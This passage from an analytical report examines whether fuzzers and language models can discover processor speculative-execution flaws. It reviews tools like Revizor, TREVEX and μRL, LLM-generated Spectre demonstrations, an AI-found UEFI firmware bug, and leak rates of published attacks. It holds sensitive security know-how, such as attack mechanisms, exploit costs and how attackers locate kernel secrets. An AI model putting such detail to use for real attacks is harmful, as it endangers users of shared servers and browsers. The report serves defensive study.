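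- On two AMD chips, a program could read some of the processor's configuration settings.

AMD had stated that its processors were not vulnerable to the type of leak in the last two cases. The tool also found all six known leaks that could occur in the tested settings, which is good evidence that it works. Of the ten types of leak it found, four were new, even though researchers had been studying these boundaries since 2018. However, two of the four are nearly useless to an attacker, and ten types are too few to estimate how many remain.

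False alarms were the main technical difficulty. Switching between virtual machines triggers a lot of hidden activity in the processor, and identical runs often leave different traces. The researchers therefore repeated each run and compared the distributions of the results. To save time, the tool began with 15 repetitions and went up to 320 only if a difference persisted. It still reported two false alarms over the whole campaign, both caused by bursts of noise.

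When the researchers reran the successful tests, the tool found 85% of the violations within an hour. It missed the leak in 4% of the reruns, and some leaks needed so many measurements that the researchers suspect longer testing would find more. They also left out attacks that train the branch predictor across a boundary, as some of the best-known Spectre attacks do.

The same method can check fixes. When run with known fixes in place, the tool reproduced six known weaknesses in those fixes. It also showed that an early Linux patch for the division leak did not work. Kernel developers had nearly adopted that patch before outside reviewers objected.

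Oleksenko and colleagues reported the new leaks to the processor makers in June 2024. A conference accepted their paper for 2025, but an embargo delayed it until May 2026. The two weeks of machine time were a small part of the total time.

### Searching without a contract

To test a chip against a contract, Revizor needs a simulator that can run the same instructions. The researchers' simulator handled several instructions incorrectly, so they had to leave those out. *TREVEX* (2026), by Daniel Weber and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA, describes a tool that uses neither a contract nor a simulator.

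TREVEX runs an attacker and a victim side by side on a processor core, with both executing the same or similar instructions on different data. Any hidden buffers those instructions use will then contain some of the victim's data, so the researchers don't need to know in advance which buffers matter. Each operation should produce exactly one value. If the attacker's traces in the cache show more than one, data has probably leaked from elsewhere. SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026) reports that the test takes 25 hours per chip and covers 14,000 instructions, with 100 test cases each and 100 repetitions, or 140 million runs. The team tested 20 microarchitectures from Intel, AMD and the Chinese maker Zhaoxin, which would have taken about 21 machine-days in total.

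Trevex's main discovery was Floating Point Divider State Sampling, or FP-DSS, in AMD's Zen and Zen+ processors. The circuit that divides fractional numbers keeps remnants of earlier divisions, which another program can recover. The other findings were new cases of known flaws. On Zhaoxin's chips and on AMD's from Zen to Zen 5, work that the processor would later discard could briefly continue with a wrong floating-point result. On some Intel designs that nobody had listed as affected, it could continue with a zero in place of the real value. According to CISPA's *Trevex* documentation, the tool also rediscovered the original Meltdown and several later attacks, and was the first fuzzer to detect Downfall.

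FP-DSS is closely related to the division leak that Revizor found in 2023. Oleksenko and colleagues had tested a chip from the affected AMD generations and looked specifically for leaks from division, but their default tests used only basic x86 instructions, which probably explains why they missed the floating-point version. Several flaws in the history of these tools lay just outside the area that the previous team had decided to search, which suggests that more remain near the known ones.

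### Watching the microcode

Most fuzzers for ordinary software track which parts of the program each input reaches, and build new inputs from those that reached somewhere new. This is usually impossible on a finished processor, because nobody outside the company can see which parts of the chip a test has used. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) gets around this on one Intel design, Goldmont, a low-power processor from 2016. Researchers had previously found a way to unlock an undocumented debugging mode on such chips. Fuzzilicon uses this mode to record which parts of the microcode run during each test, and steers the search towards parts that have not yet run.

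The tool runs the same test with and without speculation and compares the results to recognise a leak, much as Ormandy had done. Conference Intel's *Fuzzilicon* (2026), a summary of the team's talk, says that this comparison replaces expert analysis in detecting variants of Spectre. The tool made five new findings, including two unknown speculation flaws in the microcode, and rediscovered a class of microcode flaws previously found by hand. The paper won the best paper award at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2026.

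Even with this view into the chip, a small, old processor, the tests reached only about 16% of the microcode locations that the tool could monitor. The method also depends on the debugging mode, so outsiders cannot apply it to current Intel or AMD chips. The makers could, since they can see at least as much of their own designs.

Better feedback may not help fuzzers find flaws faster. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Bölcskei and others in which fuzzers guided by coverage of a chip's design found bugs more slowly than ones that generated tests without feedback. Collecting feedback takes time that could be spent running more tests.

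### Letting a program learn where to search

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually favours those that score well. AutoCAT (2023) applied this to caches. Its program had no description of the cache it was attacking and learned which sequence of reads would reveal a victim's behaviour. It mostly rediscovered known attack patterns, but also found a new, more efficient one. These were ordinary cache attacks that didn't require speculation.

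Tol and colleagues looked for flaws in speculation, asking whether an AI agent could find "the next Meltdown or Spectre". Their agent, μRL, builds a program one instruction at a time, up to ten instructions. After each addition, it runs the program on a real chip and reads the processor's built-in performance counters, which record events such as discarded work. The agent's score rises with the amount of discarded work, and much more if the program leaks readable data through the cache. Dividing the score by the number of instructions keeps the agent from padding its programs.

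The researchers ran the tool on two Intel processors from different generations, gathering 27 days of data on one and 20 on the other. It found eight mechanisms that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented. Each is a combination of instructions that makes the processor run ahead and then discard the work. Three worked on the older chip and seven on the newer one.

These new mechanisms could form part of an attack, but an attacker would still need a secret that the discarded work can reach. For their demonstration, the researchers switched off the standard Linux protection against Meltdown, then used one of the mechanisms to read a value they had placed in kernel memory. They argue that other software without such protection might be exposed, but they did not look for any. The leaks that Revizor and TREVEX found are stronger results in this respect, because they crossed a boundary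 that the processor was supposed to enforce.

It is also unclear how much the learning contributed. The agent did learn, since its average score rose during training, but part of what it learned was to avoid instructions that cause errors. Tol and colleagues did not make the obvious comparison, which would have been to give random generation the same number of days on the same chips. They used a language model from OpenAI only to convert instructions into numbers that the agent could process, which cost $2.46.

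Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on AutoCAT, apply a similar idea to finished chips in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Exploration of Speculative Execution Vulnerabilities*. They want to replace the manual reverse engineering that such searches have required. In their abstract, they present a method, SpecRL, but claim no new leak. So far, reinforcement learning has found new behaviour in processors, but the most serious discoveries have come from random tests run at high speed.

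### What people still do

All these tools together have found a few dozen flaws at most. Each major study reports fewer than ten, compared with the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox after one AI search. Processors may have fewer flaws than browsers, but the small number of people searching also limits the total. Michael Schwarz of CISPA co-wrote the papers on Meltdown, Medusa, Osiris, RISCover and TREVEX, and Berk Sunar worked on both Medusa and μRL. Because the same researchers appear on so many of these papers, most of the ideas in the field have probably not been tried.

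The tools run unattended for days, but researchers have to choose where they search. Oleksenko and colleagues chose settings in which at least one known leak could occur, and the TREVEX team drew on earlier attacks when designing their tests. This is reasonable, since flaws seem to cluster, but it means that the tools explore outwards from the published map that Fogh described. None has yet uncovered a kind of flaw as new as Spectre was. A researcher who suspects a flaw in an unexplored part of a chip still has to work out what a leak there would look like and write the template or contract that lets a tool test for it.

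Researchers must then explain what the tool has found. A typical report consists of a short, random-looking program and the fact that two measurements differ. Oleksenko and colleagues inspected every violation by hand. They could reliably trigger the leak between virtual machines, but when they wrote their paper they did not know its cause and were waiting for AMD to disclose it. The tool also flagged anomalies on an older AMD chip, but the investigation ended when AMD could not reproduce them on a supposedly equivalent machine. μRL's output contained many variations of each mechanism, which the μRL team had to simplify and sort into classes.

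Somebody also has to establish whether a finding matters, and the findings vary enormously.

| Finding | Tool | What an attacker could get | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak between virtual machines on AMD Zen 4 | Revizor | Another customer's data | Potentially high impact (Oleksenko and colleagues) |
| Leak of recent kernel writes on AMD Zen 4 | Revizor | Data the kernel has just handled | Potentially moderate to high (Oleksenko and colleagues) |
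| Two register leaks | Revizor | An identification number and some settings | Low; AMD does not plan a fix |
| FP-DSS on AMD Zen and Zen+ | TREVEX | Remnants of floating-point divisions | 2.0 on a ten-point scale (AMD) |
| GhostWrite on two T-Head chips | RISCover | Control of the whole machine | Complete compromise (Thomas and colleagues) |
| Eight new mechanisms on Intel chips | μRL | A component for other attacks | Demonstrated with a protection switched off |

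People can assess the same flaw differently. *TREVEX* reports that a malicious website could use FP-DSS to take data from the operating system. AMD (2026) rated the flaw low because the data involved is limited and privileged code seldom uses floating-point numbers. Xen's *x86*, an advisory from a project whose software runs virtual machines, warned that an attacker might infer other customers' data. These statements are compatible because many attackers could reach the flaw but most would get little from it. Recognizing this requires understanding how the operating system uses the floating-point unit.

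Whether a flaw is new can be a matter of judgement. When the TREVEX team reported that AMD's chips could use a wrong floating-point result under conditions nobody had described, AMD replied that a vulnerability published in 2021 already covered it. SecWest considers AMD's position defensible because the defences AMD recommended in 2021 still work, but points out that some software makers had adopted narrower defences that may not work. Anyone who counts the flaws that AI finds will face the same problem.

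The leaks from Zen 4 show how long this human work can take. A fuzzer had exposed the original leak by June 2024, in hours or days of testing. AMD warned customers about the leaks in July 2025 under the name Transient Scheduler Attacks, according to The Hacker News' *speculative execution* news page. Another team later published *SKYFALL*, an attack that builds on them and that AMD recorded under a 2026 vulnerability number. *SKYFALL* shows that a component AMD uses to speed up cache reads also handles addresses that ordinary software never sees. The team combined this with gaps in AMD's earlier repairs to extract data from confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to be protected even from the company that operates the server. It took people more than a year after the fuzzer's discovery to find out what else the leak made possible. A language model would have to take over that kind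 of work, from choosing the target to proving the damage, to speed up discovery by much more than fuzzers already have.

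## What language models have found in firmware and in chips

In 2026 language models found thousands of flaws in software and at least one serious flaw in the firmware that most servers run. They have also written working versions of known speculation attacks, but nobody appears to have credited a model with discovering a new one.

The evidence is strongest for software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects. Such counts mean little unless people have checked the findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that outside security firms triage what Claude finds and notify the maintainers. It defines "candidates" separately as all distinct crashes or suspected flaws before triage, so their count measures a model's output rather than the number of real flaws. As far as Anthropic knew,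 maintainers had patched 629 of the disclosed flaws, about one in eight. The others aren't necessarily false alarms, since maintainers can be slow to work through reports, but a patch is the clearest sign that a project's developers accepted a finding.

### An 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

The best-documented case near the hardware is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. The flaw is in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network rather than from its own disk, as companies often do when setting up many servers at once. That code miscalculates a length, so incoming data can overflow the memory meant to hold it.

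An attacker needs no password but must reach the machine during the short time it boots over the network. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), a successful attack will at least crash the machine. An attacker who knows which firmware build it runs can also take control before the operating system loads. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

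Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks possible findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The team then wrote demonstration code that started an unsigned operating system on a test machine even though Secure Boot, which should have blocked it, was on.

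An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September, working from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all of these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

Both companies date the mistake to April 2008. Earlier coverage called the flaw 16 years old because it counted from November 2010, when the same mistake entered the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Anthropic said that maintainers revised the code four times and that neither security auditors nor fuzzing projects noticed the problem, as reported in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026).

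A careful person with enough time could probably have found this flaw too. The package that contains the code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, The Hacker News reports, and in February TianoCore ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. In January 2024 researchers had disclosed nine other flaws, known together as PixieFail, in the same package. The case therefore supports the second premise, that skilled labour is scarce, more clearly than it supports the idea that models can find flaws that people cannot.

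Two AI systems found the same flaw about four months apart. It was in a package with nine recent flaws and no maintainer, an obvious place for both companies to look. As with Meltdown, the overlap therefore doesn't show that few flaws are left.

Google and Anthropic coordinated their response through Akrites, a body that the Linux Foundation launched in June. The fix entered EDK II on 15 October, five months after Google's discovery, and TianoCore published its advisory a week later. Before the fix could protect any servers, it had to pass from the open-source project to chip makers and firmware developers, then to server makers, and finally to customers' machines, as 商傳媒's *Anthropic 未發布 AI 抓出伺服器 18 年重大漏洞* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. The server maker HPE lists repaired firmware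 dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). As of 2 December nobody had reported a real attack, although ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) mentions reports of exploit code in three public repositories.

Although firmware runs close to the processor, finding this flaw was a software task. A model could read the faulty calculation in public source code, whereas a speculation flaw has no such faulty line to read. New firmware removes the faulty calculation completely.

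### More than 200 flaws from Intel and AMD

In November 2026, Intel and AMD published over 50 advisories covering more than 200 vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026). The products involved suggest that these were not all processor flaws, so the total does not show that a wave of hardware discoveries has arrived. OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of Kovacs's article, describes the main products.

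| Affected product | What it does | Where the flaws lie |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's TDX migration component | Helps move protected virtual machines between servers | Software |
| Intel's BigDL | Supports AI and data analysis; Intel has discontinued it | Software |
| AMD's UEFI firmware | Starts the machine | Firmware |
| AMD's Radeon and Instinct products | Graphics and AI computing | Could be drivers, firmware or circuits |
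| AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization | Protects virtual machines from the server's operator | Could be firmware or circuits |

Intel accounted for more than 100 of the vulnerabilities. All three of its critical ones were in the migration component of TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and one could let a remote attacker run code. These flaws are in software, but they could undermine a security feature of the chip.

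OffSeq doesn't separate silicon flaws from code flaws in its total or credit any person or AI with finding them, so the total can't be used to estimate how many silicon flaws AI has found. Even the original advisories might not provide that information, because acknowledgements usually name the person or company that reported a flaw and don't have to mention the tools they used.

At least one new silicon flaw came to light that week. Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in AMD's Turin server processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). All three belong to the Transient Scheduler Attacks family, which includes the leaks Revizor found in Zen 4. Two had been publicly known in older chips since July 2025. The third, which the Xen project calls TSA-Fill, was new and may let an attacker infer data held in the cache closest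 to the processor core. Google rated the issue medium severity. AMD said all three attacks are complex and require the attacker to already be running code on the machine.

AMD had said that its Zen 5 processors, which include Turin, were not vulnerable to the two older flaws. Xen has since corrected that statement, in a passage quoted by The Hacker News. This is at least the second time AMD has been wrong about which of its chips leak, since Revizor had already found a kind of leak that the company had ruled out. A model that had read AMD's bulletins would have learned that Zen 5 was safe from the two flaws, so wide reading about processors is an advantage only if the model also tests what it has read.

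### Known attacks for $1.25

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write demonstration code for speculation attacks that researchers had already published. They wanted to help defenders check their own machines. Public code exists for most well-known attacks, but each version suits the chip its writer used, and adapting it to another chip normally takes an expert.

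The researchers used three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and the open model Qwen3-Coder (July 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result, a 100% success rate on Spectre-v1, one of the original variants. Qwen3-Coder reached 80% on Prime+Probe, an ordinary cache attack from 2006. Producing a successful program could cost as little as $1.25 and take less than four minutes. All three models are old as of December 2026, so current ones would probably do better.

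These figures depend heavily on how much help the models had. In one experiment, Dipta and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder ten times in each of four set-ups, all on one ARM server processor. A run succeeded if the program correctly recovered at least half of the secret data. The success rates for the four set-ups were 0%, 10%, 50% and 70%.

Each set-up had only ten runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If two equally good set-ups succeeded seven times in total, a split as uneven as 0 against 7 would occur about three times in a thousand, so the right help made a real difference. If they succeeded twelve times in total, a split at least as uneven as 5 against 7 would occur about two times in three, so the experiment can't show that the best set-up was better than the second best.

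When the models failed, they often produced the right components of an attack but put them in the wrong places. Dipta and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a working understanding of cause and effect inside the processor. In the set-up that never succeeded, when the model's program leaked nothing, the model often wrongly attributed this to the chip's protections or background noise and stopped correcting the program.

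### Why discovery is harder

Dipta and colleagues were reproducing known attacks, so they knew what kind of leak to expect. They used correct versions of the attacks to work out what the models were getting wrong. If a program failed on a chip known to leak, the program or its settings had to be at fault.

When a researcher looking for a new flaw runs a test that shows nothing, the program may be wrong, the measurement may be too noisy, or there may be no flaw to find. The researcher has to decide whether to keep pursuing the idea, and nobody can supply the correct answer. The unaided model in *uGen* handled this decision badly even when a correct answer existed.

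False alarms also become a much bigger problem when a model looks for new attacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it tries 1,000 ideas, of which two are real attacks, and that it recognises both but also wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. It will report about 52 discoveries, 50 of them false. The same model would look much more reliable in a reproduction experiment, because the attack it is asked to reproduce is always real.

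A simple test solves part of this problem. A tester can put a random value somewhere the attacking program isn't allowed to read, and accept a discovery only if the program recovers the value. A convincing explanation from a model isn't enough to pass. But the test works best on flaws that expose data directly, and early signs of a new leak are often much weaker. The first sign may be a small, unexplained difference in timing, and someone has to decide whether it deserves another week of work.

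Reproduction is still useful in a search for new flaws, because a small team that can get test programs for a few dollars each can try more ideas. That would speed up human discovery even if no model ever produced an original idea about processors. Outsiders might find the speedup hard to notice, because the resulting papers would look like ordinary academic work.

### The public record in December 2026

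Arteris wrote in May 2026 that no frontier model (one of the most capable available) had found a Spectre-class flaw. This admission is more credible because it ran against the company's commercial interest.

Several speculation attacks have become public in 2026. In September, the VUSec research group disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a new Spectre attack on Intel, AMD and Arm processors (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into processor instructions while it runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and the attack also applies to other language systems and to the operating system's kernel. *SKYFALL* described an attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, and TSA-Fill followed in November.

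Kovacs credits VUSec's researchers with finding Branch Target Reuse. *SKYFALL* presents its findings as the team's own analysis, and The Hacker News doesn't say who found TSA-Fill. Any of these people may have used a language model to write code or search the literature, but that wouldn't mean the model made the discovery. So what Arteris wrote in May probably still holds, although announcements alone can't prove it.

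The silence is weak evidence about the newest models because processor flaws stay secret for months. Spectre and Meltdown became public seven months after Horn's report, and the Zen 4 leaks took 13 months. If a model had found a comparable flaw the day after Arteris's statement, and disclosure also took 13 months, the public would not hear of it until June 2027. Even the EDK II flaw, which needed only a change to open-source code, took five months. So the record up to December 2026 is mainly evidence about models from 2025 and earlier.

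Models may also make slower progress on chips than on most software. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,090 flaws in November, after about 1,400 in October, and that each month's total exceeded that of any previous full year. Attackers were using only one of the November flaws before the fix came out. Childs, who writes for a programme that buys information about flaws from researchers, finds this unsurprising, arguing that AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. If that is right, processors should be even harder for outsiders, who can't see the design and often can't read the patches, because makers encrypt their microcode updates.

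That second barrier may be weakening. One of the three attacks in *SKYFALL* recovers AMD's microcode patches in decrypted form, and another exposes the firmware's protected memory. The attack requires privileged access, which a researcher who owns the machine already has. Readable patches would be close to the material language models handle best. A model could compare the microcode before and after a repair, work out what the maker had changed, and suggest where similar mistakes might remain. Nobody has yet shown this working on a current processor, and microcode covers only part of what a chip does.

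### Testing a model that has read about Spectre

A controlled test could be a faster way to learn whether models can discover processor flaws than waiting for disclosures. Asking a model to find Spectre on an old chip would not work, because every capable model's training data includes the discoverers' papers and eight years of explanations, lectures and defences.

A small calculation shows how little such a test would reveal. Suppose that a model which can only recall published attacks would find Spectre 90% of the time, and that a model capable of real discovery would also find it 90% of the time. Success then gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Now take a flaw that neither model has read about. If the first would find it 1% of the time and the second 20%, a success makes real discovery 20 times as likely, relative to recall, as it seemed before. (The percentages are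 invented, but any similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.)

The ideal test of whether AI could have found Spectre would use a model trained only on text from before 2018. Its training data would include the work on cache timing and branch prediction that people combined to create the attack, but not the attack itself. It would also have far less training data than a current model, including less code and fewer examples of technical reasoning. If it failed, nobody could tell whether finding Spectre was beyond AI in general or the model was too weak.

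A more practical option is to use a flaw that became public after a model's training ended. Claude Sonnet 4's training data runs to March 2025, according to Dipta and colleagues, and AMD announced the Zen 4 leaks that July. A tester could give the model an unpatched Zen 4 machine with no internet access and ask it to look for data crossing between virtual machines. The tester would know that a leak existed, but the model could not have learned about it in training.

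However, the training data has to end before the first public patch, which can come earlier than the announcement. Microcode that deals with the Zen 5 flaws had been in a public collection of Linux firmware since 23 September, according to Xen's advisory, about seven weeks before Google's warning. A model trained on the update, or on notes about it, might learn where to look. An outsider may find it hard to establish when the first patch appeared.

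This approach also always tests older models. A fair test of the newest one needs a flaw that is still secret, and chip makers are the organisations most likely to have some. For 13 months, AMD knew about leaks in Zen 4 that almost nobody else knew about. A maker in that position could give a new model one of the affected chips and see how far it got. The maker would learn how soon outsiders might find the same flaw, which would help it decide how long an embargo can safely last, but it would have less reason to publish the result.

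A test would also be more convincing if some of the machines had the flaw repaired, so that a model gained nothing by reporting leaks everywhere. The test should compare the model with a good fuzzer given the same chips and the same number of hours. Revizor usually needed less than an hour to find a leak again, so a language model that took a week to find the same leaks would be impressive engineering but would add little to what researchers can already do. It matters more whether a model can find leaks that the fuzzer misses, or choose a new area for the fuzzer to search.

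The test also needs enough flaws. A model that found none of ten hidden flaws could still have a true success rate of about one in four, because a model that good would miss all ten about 5% of the time. It would have to miss 30 in a row for a tester to conclude with similar confidence that its success rate is below 10%. Known speculation flaws are rare, and few became public after any given model's training ended, so a test that uses only real ones is very unlikely to be large enough.

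Testers could create more cases by adding unpublished flaws to an open processor design and running the altered versions on reprogrammable chips. Some models would receive the design's source code (RTL) and others only the finished machine. Comparing their results would help measure how much protection chip makers get from keeping their designs secret, which the case for AI discovery largely depends on.

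Engineers who plant flaws tend to invent variations on what they already know, so a model might find all of them and still miss a leak as unfamiliar as Spectre was in 2017. Open designs are also usually simpler than the main processors from Intel and AMD, with fewer undocumented features that could interact. A high score on planted flaws would therefore be most convincing if the same model also found a recent, real flaw in a commercial chip without having been trained on or given a description of that flaw.

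## What an attacker gains, and how a flawed chip is repaired

The fourth premise is that these flaws are useful to attackers and slow to repair. There is good reason to doubt that they are useful, because almost nine years after Spectre and Meltdown became public, nobody appears to have published a case of criminals or spies stealing anything with a speculation attack. Even specialists have found it hard to attack ordinary software this way. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an attack in which one program read another's secrets, which the researcher believed was the first such attack on real programs.

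Most attackers have easier options than a speculation attack. Someone who can run a program on an office computer can usually copy the user's files and saved passwords directly, and a convincing email is often enough to get that program running. A speculation attack is slower, has to be adapted to the particular processor, and normally lets the attacker read data but not change it.

AI could strengthen this objection at first and weaken it later. While models are finding thousands of software flaws and maintainers are struggling to fix them, attackers have less reason than ever to target processors. If defenders eventually fix most of the flaws in important software, as Mozilla hopes to do with Firefox, flaws in chips will become more attractive to attackers.

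### Why the silence proves little

Speculation attacks leave no traces in ordinary log files, so victims may never learn of them. But investigators sometimes recover an attacker's tools, and insiders sometimes talk. Suppose each use had a 2% chance of coming to light (an invented figure). The chance that every use stayed secret would be 82% for ten uses and less than 2% for 200. The absence of reported uses is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals don't use these attacks routinely, but it is weak evidence about whether an intelligence agency has used one a few times against carefully chosen targets.

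Chip makers can't settle the question either. According to *TONTOU* (2026), Intel stated that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. But Intel was responding to one particular technique, and a chip maker sees little of what runs on its processors after selling them.

Attackers also need less and less expertise. Dipta and colleagues got working demonstrations of known attacks from language models for as little as $1.25 each. Other tools automate the tedious search for code in the victim's software that an attack can use. VUSec's *Inspecting the Residual Attack Surface of Cross-privilege Spectre v2* presents one that found enough such code in the Linux kernel to get past all of Intel's deployed defences. In *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (August 2026), AMD responded to a paper that introduced another tool, SymSpec.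 The company said that the paper described no new vulnerability and that AMD's existing advice still worked. That may well be right, but a tool can make an old flaw easier to exploit without revealing a new one. Both tools use symbolic execution, a long-established way of working out what code could do with any input, and neither depends on a language model.

The best reply to the objection is that on shared servers, an attacker can rent space next to other people's data. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, published VMScape, an attack that let a virtual machine read its host's memory at 32 bytes a second on AMD's Zen 4. They demonstrated it by stealing a disk-encryption key. Their abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, lists weaknesses in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake processors. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* notes that the attack worked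 from a virtual machine with default settings, whereas Horn's original demonstration had needed a particular version of the host's software.

In August 2026 researchers attacked Cloudflare Workers, a commercial service that runs small programs for many customers on shared machines. They leaked a login token from one program to another on the same machine, according to *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT* (Jungco, 2026). Cloudflare says it has since mitigated the technique. Services like this deliberately give programs only coarse clocks, which make small time differences hard to detect. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper on such attacks, reports a way around this limit that stays stable in a production cloud. An earlier attack that relied only on repeating the leak extracted just 120 bits an hour.

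### An attack on the defences

Many defences against Spectre wipe or isolate the branch predictor so that an attacker's training of it cannot influence the kernel. In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT showed that these defences share a weakness, because there is always a short gap between when the processor cleans the predictor and when it uses it. On AMD's chips the gap is only two instructions long, typically tens of nanoseconds. An interrupt, a routine pause to deal with something like a timer, can contaminate the predictor again if it arrives in that gap.

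The researchers tested two AMD and two Intel processors. According to The Hacker News (2026), they caused wrong guesses in kernel code on three of them. This happened in 0.75% of attempts on AMD's Zen 2, 0.22% on Intel's Arrow Lake and 0.037% on Intel's older Cascade Lake Refresh. They saw no wrong guesses on AMD's Zen 4. These rates are low, but a program can make many attempts.

The researchers went on to steal data only on Zen 2. They first had to get past a defence that hides where the kernel sits in memory. According to MIT EECS, in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses in your computer's processor*, this took about nine minutes and worked ten times out of ten. They could then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, they found and copied the file that holds the system's password hashes. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, so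 a thief still has to guess the password, but can test guesses privately and very fast.

AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected but attributes the problem to the way Linux implements the defence. Intel decided that its existing advice covered the behaviour and that no new defence was needed, though it paid the researchers a bonus. The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in that advice. Arm said that some of its chips may behave similarly, but that an attacker would not directly control the processor's guess.

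Trujillo and Yan believe someone could complete the attack on Intel chips by combining it with earlier work on code already in the kernel. Nobody has demonstrated this, but it is plausible because VUSec's 2024 search of the Linux kernel had already found enough such code to attack Intel processors.

### Branch Target Reuse

Just-in-time compilers constantly write new processor instructions into memory and delete old ones. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this because the branch predictor can retain the addresses where deleted code began. When the compiler puts new code in the same place, the processor may briefly run it from the wrong point and skip a safety check.

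The results depended heavily on the software.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Two complete attacks; arbitrary memory read on recent Intel processors at 8 bytes a second |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | Feasible on Intel, at an estimated tens of bytes a second; a complete browser attack needs more work |
| Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages | Not yet; the engine's own activity erased the leftover guesses too soon |

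On a standard installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, the attack obtained the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). If someone completed the Firefox attack, it would affect far more people, because a malicious web page could read data from other tabs. Firefox is exposed partly because it does not yet fully separate websites into different processes, and Mozilla's preferred response is to finish separating them.

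The processor makers told VUSec that their chips already have a way to clear the predictor and that software should use it. Each affected program then needed its own repair. The Linux developers now clear the predictor when the kernel reuses memory that held compiled code, and Oracle randomised where GraalVM places such code.

### RISC-V chips

In August 2026, researchers from CISPA and the Belgian university KU Leuven showed that three RISC-V processors on sale, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920, were vulnerable to every major variant of Spectre, as SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports. On the C910, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Some people had assumed that RISC-V processors, many of which are simpler than those from Intel and AMD, would escape Spectre.

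RISC-V chips have the same problem as other processors but lack most of the repairs. Software defences written for other processors don't carry over directly, because RISC-V chips differ so much from one another and software has few ways to find out what is inside them. Linux has accepted some patches, and both companies are working on the findings. The two T-Head chips also have GhostWrite, a flaw that gives an attacker full control of the machine, so an attacker has little reason to use Spectre against them until the owner has dealt with GhostWrite.

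### What 338 bytes a second can steal

At 338 bytes per second, an attack would take about 12 seconds to copy a 4,096-byte page, the unit in which operating systems usually manage memory. A gigabyte would take about 34 days. Copying all the memory of a server with 256 gigabytes would take 24 years, and most of the contents would have changed long before then.

But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes. The table shows the same division for other published rates, without accounting for errors or preparation.

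| Attack | Bytes a second | 32-byte key | 4-kilobyte page | 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack by repetition alone | 0.004 | 2 hours | 11 days | 7,600 years |
| MIT attack, AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 | 6 seconds | 12 minutes | 6 years |
| Branch Target Reuse, Intel | 8 | 4 seconds | 9 minutes | 4 years |
| VMScape, AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 second | 2 minutes | 1 year |
| Spectre on RISC-V, T-Head C910 | 338 | 0.1 seconds | 12 seconds | 34 days |
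| VUSec's 2024 attack, Intel | 3,500 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 3 days |

Errors add to these times. If the MIT figure of 92% means that each byte is correct 92% of the time, and errors are independent, a single pass would read all 32 bytes of a key correctly only about 7% of the time, so the attacker would need to read the key several times and compare the results.

The danger therefore depends mostly on whether the attacker knows where the secret is. VUSec's researchers could find the password hash while leaking only 8 bytes a second because the kernel keeps orderly records of every running program and its memory, which they followed to the hash. Their faster attack from 2024 reached a similar hash in one minute, one of the researchers told IT Brew (*Linux systems running on Intel processors may be far more vulnerable*, 2024). Following a kernel's records mainly requires understanding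 its source code, which is public for Linux. Language models are good at this kind of task, so they could make a slow leak more dangerous without finding a new flaw in the processor.

### A leak from an AI accelerator

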